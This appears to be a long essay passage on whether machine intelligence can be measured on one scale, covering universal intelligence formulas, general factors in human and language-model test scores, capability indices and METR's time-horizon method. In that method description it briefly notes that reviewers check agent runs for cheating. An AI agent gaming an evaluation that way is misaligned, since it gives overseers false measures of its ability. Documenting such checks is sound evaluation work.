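IQ doesn't solve the problem. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount that it began as a child's mental age divided by real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Test makers now fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 instead, so an IQ shows only how someone compares with a group of other people. With the standard deviation of 15 points usual in American tests, about one person in 740 scores above 145, and one in a billion above 190. A machine with an IQ of 250 would have outscored everybody, but the number wouldn't show by how much. Legg and Hutter add that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the group of machines used for comparison would keep changing as technology improved.

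Individual skills are easier to measure than to combine into one number. Chess ratings form an interval scale, because a lead of a given size means the same expected odds anywhere on the scale. The time a machine needs to prove a theorem is on a ratio scale.

### Adding up abilities

Suppose that a person and two machines take tests of mathematical proofs, housework and negotiation, each marked out of 100.

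| | Proofs | Housework | Negotiation | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 90 | 70 | 66.7 | 54 |
| Machine A | 95 | 20 | 60 | 58.3 | 77 |
| Machine B | 95 | 92 | 75 | 87.3 | 88.7 |

The person beats machine A when the scores are weighted equally, but loses badly when proofs count for 60% of the total. The scores don't show which weights are right. A mathematics department and a family that needs help at home would choose different weights, and neither would be wrong.

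Even with equal weights, an average depends on how many points each examiner gives for a given difference in skill. Suppose the examiners mark housework more leniently, so that the person's score rises from 90 to 95 and machine A's from 20 to 60. The person and machine A still rank in the same order on every test, but machine A now has the higher average, 71.7 to 68.3.

People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on the winner. With the original marks and a weight of 0.3 for negotiation, machine A outscores the person whenever proofs have a weight above about 0.42. Someone who gives proofs a weight of 0.5 and someone who gives them 0.6 would therefore both rank machine A higher.

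Machine B does better than the person on all three tests, so it beats the person with any positive weights. This is called dominance, which means being at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Dominance requires only a rank order on each ability, so lenient marking can't overturn it. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and therefore dominates all of humanity. His definition doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, although the word "far" in it does require more than a rank order.

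However, dominance often gives no answer, as with the person and machine A. If abilities were unrelated and each was equally likely to favor either side, one of two contestants would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only once in 512 times with ten. Dominance would be more common if contestants who were good at one thing tended to be good at others, which is a statistical question.

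Dominance also depends on which abilities are tested. Suppose the examiners add a test of whether a soup needs more salt. The person scores 80 and machine B, which can't taste, scores 0, so machine B no longer dominates. Anyone who says that machines will surpass people at everything therefore has to say what "everything" includes.

### A formula for every machine

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid drawing up such a list by including every task a computer could set. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent (a person or a program) repeatedly chooses an action, and an environment returns an observation and a reward.

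In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change strategy.

They define the universal intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

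- π (pi) is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
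- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

Weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

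The weighting strongly favors generalists. A specialist that earns the full reward in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else, scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A beginner that earns only half the reward in a 3-bit environment scores about 0.06. Real environments take far more bits to describe, but Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learning program that only remembers which action has earned the best reward after each observation.

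Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, but they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. If so, the measure might rank a machine above humans long before people would call it smarter.

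Other critics reject the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

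### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging problem with the formula is that K, the length of a program, depends on the language the program is written in, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe on one machine may take 40 on another, which divides its weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter call their measure "a single scale" for comparing agents, but they acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how two agents compare.

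Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the change can be. They consider an environment in which one choice of first action brings the full reward forever and any other brings nothing. They prove that some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, leaving a little for every other environment. On such a machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action.

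Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on a different one. For any program, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter designed these reference machines to cause problems, and they say that people should regard the machines as unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between two simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But when Leike and Hutter wrote, nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine. One could require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The result shows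 that somebody must decide which reference machines are sensible before the formula can determine whether a person is smarter than Deep Blue, though it doesn't show that sensible machines would give different answers. An average similarly requires somebody to choose the weights.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all the environments a computer could simulate. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that forever rewards one of them for what it did and gives the other nothing. Dominance is therefore useful only for a limited list of tasks, and no machine could be better than people at everything.

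Even if we accept the formula, we can't use it to say that one agent is many times as intelligent as another. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores ½. Since every score is below 1, not even AIXI would then be twice as intelligent as the random agent. The formula ranks agents, and the differences between their scores may be meaningful, but it doesn't provide the "orders of magnitude" in the singularity hypothesis.

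### Intelligence as efficiency

Some definitions measure what a system achieves relative to what it uses. François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill alone because developers can increase it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that teachers make a similar distinction when they call a child gifted for learning quickly rather than for knowing a lot.

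In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the final test differs from the practice. Averaging over the tasks gives the system's intelligence.

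Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game, with the same generalization difficulty. If priors and experience add up to 0.4 for the first system and 0.8 for the second, the first is twice as intelligent at that game. This ratio is meaningful because a total of zero would mean that a system needed no information at all.

Chollet faces the same difficulty when he combines different games, because each task needs a value and he calls the choice between one range of tasks and another "entirely subjective". He therefore disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. He thinks people should measure AI on tasks that matter to people, because they can't currently assess any others meaningfully.

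Chollet also limits his measure to comparing systems that can learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. It could compare how quickly a novice and a grandmaster learned to play at club level, but not how well they eventually played. This makes the measure awkward for defining the singularity, which is supposed to involve machines that reach levels no person can. A machine could surpass people at every task and still be less intelligent by this measure, if it needed far more information to learn.

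Chollet created the ARC puzzles to test for this kind of intelligence. People find them easy, and memorized answers don't help. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

Muehlhauser and Salamon used a different kind of efficiency in their 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion. They defined intelligence as optimization power, the ability to steer the world toward preferred outcomes, divided by the resources used. One way to measure optimization power is by how unlikely the outcome would be by chance. Suppose one system uses 10 units of energy to reach a one-in-a-thousand outcome, which is about 10 bits of optimization, and another uses 40 units to reach a one-in-a-million outcome, about 20 bits. The second system gets the better result, but by this definition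 the first is twice as intelligent, at 1 bit per unit against ½. If the second system took a quarter as long as the first, dividing by time instead of energy would reverse the ranking.

Legg and Hutter rejected definitions that count efficiency as part of intelligence. They pointed out that if a rat had human-level abilities, people would not consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The objection is stronger for the singularity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so under such a definition a data center that outthought every scientist might count as less intelligent than any of them because it used far more power. Efficiency affects how many such machines people can afford to run, but that is separate from what each machine can do.

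Counting several resources at once doesn't remove the problem. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to living things by dividing the skill gained by the sum of the data, energy, development and time it required. To add these together, someone has to choose conversion rates between them, such as how many joules count as one hour.

### The case against a ladder

Some critics conclude that people should stop ranking minds. Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says there is no scientific evidence that such an order exists. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. Riemer and Peter (2026)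 also hold that there is "no single ladder" of intelligence.

Kelly's animal examples show that many minds can't be ranked on a single scale, but some pairs can still be ranked, because one mind is at least as good as the other at every ability on a reasonable list and better at some. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better," but this could turn out to be false. If an entity did do everything better than humans, most people would call it smarter than they are, and they would be right about the facts even if Kelly objected to the word.

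He bases the prediction on the engineering rule that nobody can optimize everything at once, so a general-purpose device can't outperform specialized ones. No single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a group can. But the rule describes a limit on what designers can achieve with given resources, so it rules out a machine that surpasses people at everything only if human abilities are already near that limit.

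People clearly aren't near the limit in chess. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programmers can now easily write software that plays far better. The group, which includes the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, uses this example to argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, people are good at tasks that mattered to their survival and bad at many others, but can't see these blind spots. The example also weakens Kelly's argument, because a machine can be worse than the best specialized machine at each task and still be better than people at all of them, if people are far enough from the limit.

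Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, with all problems counting equally, no learning method does better than any other. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If both continuations count equally, every guessing rule is right half the time. A learner can do better only by assuming that some patterns are more common than others, and it will do worse wherever that assumption is false. Chollet also draws on the theorem, but notes that the real world doesn't contain every possible problem in equal numbers. The theorem therefore rules out a mind that is best at every possible problem, but not one that is better than people at the problems that actually occur.

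Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, both men hold that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In the two men's view, a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems within those limits. The two sides mostly disagree about what "general" means. Neither claim settles whether people and machines can be ranked on the problems they both face.

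Goldfeder and colleagues would also use a single measure, how quickly an AI learns. They want researchers to aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Different tasks take different amounts of time to learn, so somebody still has to decide how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility" but leave others to define it.

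### One ability that feeds on itself

The lack of a single scale weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion less than Kelly supposes, because Chalmers's version requires only one ability that a system can use to build systems with more of it. AI systems could keep getting better at designing AI even if nobody can measure their overall intelligence.

How much other abilities improve depends on how closely they are linked to the ability to design AI. Suppose that design ability doubles ten times, and that each doubling makes the machines 10% better at physics. They end up 1,024 times as good at design but only 2.6 times as good at physics. If skill at housework has no link to design, it doesn't improve at all. The machines' abilities would then be very uneven, and the machines might not dominate people even after an enormous intelligence explosion.

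This argument still needs a scale for the one ability that grows. Chalmers's proportionality thesis uses percentages, so it needs a ratio scale, but researchers can often find one for a narrow ability. They can measure how much computing power a design needs to reach a fixed level of performance, or how many hours of expert work it replaces. These measures may disagree, and r, the returns to research effort, can change depending on which one is used. But this is a practical measurement problem, much smaller than that of weighing skill at proofs against skill at housework.

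Given Chalmers's reply, someone who predicts an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines ever faster, can ignore Kelly's objection. But to predict that these machines will then surpass all human capabilities, they also have to show that the other abilities are linked closely enough to the ability to design machines.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two ways of being smarter, which involve different kinds of scale. A mind with weak superhumanity thinks like a person but much faster. His example is a captive who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. A mind with strong superhumanity would differ from a human one in more than speed, though he found it hard to say exactly how.

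To show why speed might not be enough, Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. The dog would presumably have many thoughts in that time, but it would not discover arithmetic.

Speed is on a ratio scale, so "a million times faster" can be taken literally. A forecaster could also describe a weakly superhuman mind fairly well as a person with a great deal of time. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence relied on this model, and that thinking about strong superhumanity would lead to better guesses about the world after the singularity. But he had no scale for strong superhumanity. A natural test is whether one mind can do things that the other couldn't do in any amount of time. By that test,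 people are above dogs, and a machine might be above people, but the test gives only an order and doesn't show whether the two gaps are the same size.

If Hassabis is right about the brain, a person with unlimited time, memory and data could eventually learn anything a computer can do, including whatever a superhuman machine does, while a dog may not be able to. Strong superhumanity would then be a matter of how much time and memory a mind needs. But Kelly argues that all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time". Someone who lives for eighty years could not understand a proof that takes a million years to follow. A large enough difference in speed or memory could therefore have the same practical effect as a difference in kind.

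Strong superhumanity would also be hard to detect with any test designed for people. Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since a task nobody could do would serve no purpose. A machine with an ability that people lack entirely might therefore get full marks on every human test, the same score as a machine only slightly better than the best people.

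## Do tests find one general ability in humans and in AI models?

One mind would often dominate another if minds that were good at one thing tended to be good at everything else. People show this tendency. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject usually did well in the others, and were also better than average at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since tested people on tasks ranging from vocabulary to mentally rotating shapes, and the scores almost always correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

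### The general factor in people

Factor analysis summarizes such correlations in a few numbers. In its simplest form, principal component analysis, researchers convert every score into standard deviations above or below the test's average, so that a hard test and an easy one count equally. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variance (the spread between people). If this sum, called the first component, accounts for far more variance than any later component, they call it the general factor, or g.

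When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share of the variance that the first component explains has a simple formula, where k is the number of tests:

share = (1 + (k − 1) · r) ÷ k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for 46% of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, the share would still be 10%, because the first component always accounts for at least one test's worth of variance. Factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variance that the tests have in common, and gives 40% here. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) puts the usual share for people taking real tests at 40 to 60%.

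That leaves a lot of room for individual strengths and weaknesses. If g explains half the variance in a test, about one in six people who are one standard deviation above average in g (ahead of about 84% of the population) will still score below average on that test.

The general factor, g, is very reliable. Krakauer cites research in which separately designed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. g also predicts job performance, education and health. But psychologists disagree about what causes it. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Others think that developing one ability helps develop others, or that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes.

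Godfrey Thomson made the argument about shared processes in 1916. If an imaginary mind consists of 100 small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten tests, the first component then explains 55% of the variance, which is within the usual human range, even though this mind has no general ability. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a single underlying ability but doesn't prove that there is one.

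The factor also describes differences between people, which need not resemble what goes on inside any one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

Like an IQ, a g score shows where a person stands among the people tested, rather than how much of something the person has. If everyone in a town had the same abilities, their scores would not differ and factor analysis would find no g, even though they could reason as well as anyone else.

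### The same analysis with AI models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models in place of schoolchildren and benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in place of school subjects. The first attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), found three factors rather than one and named them reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text).

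Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found a general factor stronger than the human one. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test and left out spatial ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reported that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in the benchmark scores of roughly 100 public models.

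Newer studies also find a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor behind ten popular benchmarks and treats this as a defect of the benchmarks, since many of them measure much the same thing. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the entries were missing, so his main analysis covers only the 19 models with scores on all five of his core tests. The research group Epoch AI analyzed a wider range of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

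| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 66% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |
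| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later, out of 39 | Principal components | First component with about half |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Principal component analysis gives higher figures than strict factor analysis, and using fewer tests also raises the share. The first component would explain 20% of the variance in five completely unrelated tests, but less than 3% in 39. Epoch AI's "about half" may therefore be as impressive as a much higher figure from a handful of tests. But Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

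The choice of models matters even more. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 18 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Many studies of AI mix models released years apart, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that such models perform differently on almost any task.

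Krakauer corrected for release date, which alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five tests. When he analyzed only how far each model scored above or below what its date predicted, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So the general factor doesn't come only from comparing old models with new ones.

Krakauer also argues that the factor is breaking up. On four tests, its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Newer models also score close to 100% on some of the older tests, so the remaining differences there are largely noise, which lowers correlations.

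He finds further evidence of specialization in the correlations that remain after he removes the general factor from the five core tests. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24. The calculation would produce roughly this average even if there were no trade-off between abilities. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it makes each model's leftover scores add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on another, and for five tests this forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations are more interesting. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic still correlates with writing short programs.

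### How Epoch AI turns benchmarks into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the common factor to practical use. Companies stop using a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

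expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The next table uses two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 130 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 160 |
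|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose model A has taken only the easier test, model C only the harder one, and model B both. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C.

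The formula still holds if every capability and difficulty rises by 1,000, so someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large its units are. Epoch AI did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The result is at best an interval scale, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 20-point gap is still meaningful, because on a given benchmark it always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, about 7.4 for the benchmarks in the table.

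This works only if one number describes a model well. Epoch AI found that the index reproduces most benchmark scores closely. It also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high between tests from different categories (0.68) as between tests from the same category (0.79). The index is a poor guide to specialized models, because a model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere can still get a low value.

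### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to improve one by one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities. Similarly, rich countries tend to have better hospitals, roads and schools than poor ones because money improves all three, although building better roads doesn't itself improve hospitals or schools.

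AI models have many such common causes. A bigger model trained on more data by a company with more money is likely to be better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that model size alone accounted for 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Krakauer's correction for release date doesn't remove these causes, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

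The size of the common factor can't settle the matter, because benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The variation that the factor doesn't explain is a little more informative. Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and act on their own, and those models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

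The answer affects how far an intelligence explosion in AI design would spread to other abilities. In a deep world, the explosion could lead fairly directly to machines that surpass people at everything. In a contingent world, somebody would have to develop each of the other abilities separately, which would require more data, practice and money. That need not take long if the AI did the work.

### Measurement invariance

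Finding a strong general factor in both people and AI models wouldn't put them on one scale, because the two factors might not be the same. The next table shows invented scores for three people and three models on physics and laundry tests.

| | Physics | Laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 80 |
| Person 2 | 20 | 82 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 84 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 15 |

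Among the people, and also among the models, physics and laundry scores have a perfect positive correlation, so a single factor explains all the variance in each group. But the models score higher in physics and the people score higher in laundry, so neither group is better at both. Across all six, the correlation between the two tests is −0.90.

Suppose an examiner knows only the human pattern, in which people who score ten points higher in physics also score two points higher in laundry. Model 3 scored 90 in physics, so the examiner concludes that it must be brilliant in general and predicts a laundry score of 96, but its real score is 15.

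Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare people from different countries or generations. They check for measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. The check has three main stages:

- The same tests must belong to the same factors in both groups.
- An increase in the factor must raise each test score by the same amount in both groups.
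- Members of the two groups who have the same level of the factor must have the same expected score on each test.

The invented example fails the second stage because the models gain more laundry points than the people do for each extra physics point. It fails the third by much more, and unless the data pass that stage, nobody can tell which group has more of the factor.

There is good reason to expect real tests to fail too. Vocabulary tests are a good measure of human intelligence partly because people hear many of the same words growing up, and some learn them more readily than others. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a large vocabulary is weak evidence that it learns readily. Similarly, most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who can repeat more tend to reason better, but a pocket calculator from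 the 1970s could store eight digits and could not reason.

The general factors in the table of studies come from AI models' scores alone, so they can't show how people would score on them. To find out, researchers would have to give people and models the same varied tests and check whether the three conditions held. If the conditions did not hold, researchers could only compare people and models one ability at a time.

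In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues started with the tasks instead of the test-takers and wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. A language model then rated each question on every scale. A system's ability on one scale is roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They used this method to profile 15 language models on 63 tasks. Because the scales describe the questions, they could in principle be used to measure people too. But the method produces 18 scores, and anyone who wants a single number still has to choose how to weight them.

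### The uneven profile of late 2026

The best AI models of late 2026 have a combination of abilities that would be very strange in a person. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from across theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to a day, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several more of its answers had seemed wrong, but the experts checked again and found that the errors were in their own solutions.

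The other agents solved 46, 34, 27 and 21 problems. None of them solved the one that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve, so GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that any of them did, and more. Its advantage over physicists is limited to problems that somebody has already chosen and stated precisely. Chandra and colleagues write, from their own experience rather than measurement, that agents lack good taste in problems, tend to fix on details that people find dull, and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck.

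Household work gives a very different result. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, after five practice attempts at each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any clothing into the washing machine and left it there.

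A third kind of task has no easily checked answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, against 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

These figures are less exact than the physics scores. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% is hard to tell apart from guessing. Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect standard, because a model could disagree with them and be right. Still, the test is close to one that Epoch AI had proposed for deciding between the deep and contingent worlds, which was to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models had not trained on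 follow general capability. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that models' ability to judge research proposals has not improved along with their other abilities, though measuring the relationship would require a larger test.

An index can also leave out much of what ordinary office work requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

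Training may explain why AI does so much better on some kinds of task than on others. If a computer can check the answers, developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for correct solutions, but nobody can cheaply grade millions of research proposals. This fits the contrast between the physics calculations and the judgments about safety research. It doesn't explain the difficulty with laundry, since a simulator can check whether a shirt is in the drum. The reason there may be that language models have had very little practice with robot hands, compared with their enormous amount of practice with text and code.

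The uneven profile is compatible with the strong general factor among models, because the factor depends on how models differ from one another. A task that all of them pass or all of them fail contributes nothing to it. In the robot test, all the models walked to the goal and failed at the laundry, so a factor analysis of success rates alone would have to drop both tasks. Yet people are furthest ahead on the laundry, since nearly all of them can fill a washing machine.

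## Is the pace of smarter machines accelerating, and how could one tell?

Allen and Greaves wrote of the "accelerating pace" of smarter machines. Progress accelerates if machines gain more ability this year than they did last year. Comparing those gains requires at least an interval scale. An ordinal scale shows only which machine is better, so acceleration has no meaning on it.

The table shows five models, released a year apart, on an invented index of ability. The last two columns show the same models on a rescaled version of the index.

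| Year | Index | 2 to the power of the index | Square root of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 2.24 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, but yearly gains are constant on the index, double each year in the next column and shrink in the last. If only the order is meaningful, nobody can tell which column shows the true pace of progress. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies every difference by 1.8, so gaps that were growing still grow.

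Real measures of AI have this problem too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that must get every step of a task right, with the same small chance of error at each step. If the error rate is 1%, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 0.5% the figure is 138 steps, and at 0.25% it is 277. So if the error rate halves every year, the length of task doubles every year, and each gain is bigger than the last. It is equally correct to say that progress is slowing, because the error rate itself falls by half a percentage point, then by a quarter of a point, then by an eighth.

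### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress uses human working time as its scale. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
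2. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the agent's chance of success falling as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For example, suppose the odds of failure double whenever the length of a task doubles. An agent with a two-hour horizon then succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, two-thirds of one-hour tasks and four-fifths of half-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

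Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The choice of 50% reliability makes little difference to the trend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's doubling times as 212 days at 50% reliability and 213 days at 80%. The 80% horizon is much shorter, though, and reaches a given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon does.

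A seven-month doubling time counts as acceleration if progress is measured in hours, because each doubling adds more hours than the one before, but as a steady pace if progress is measured in doublings. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, so the evidence at that time did not favor a doubling time that kept shrinking.

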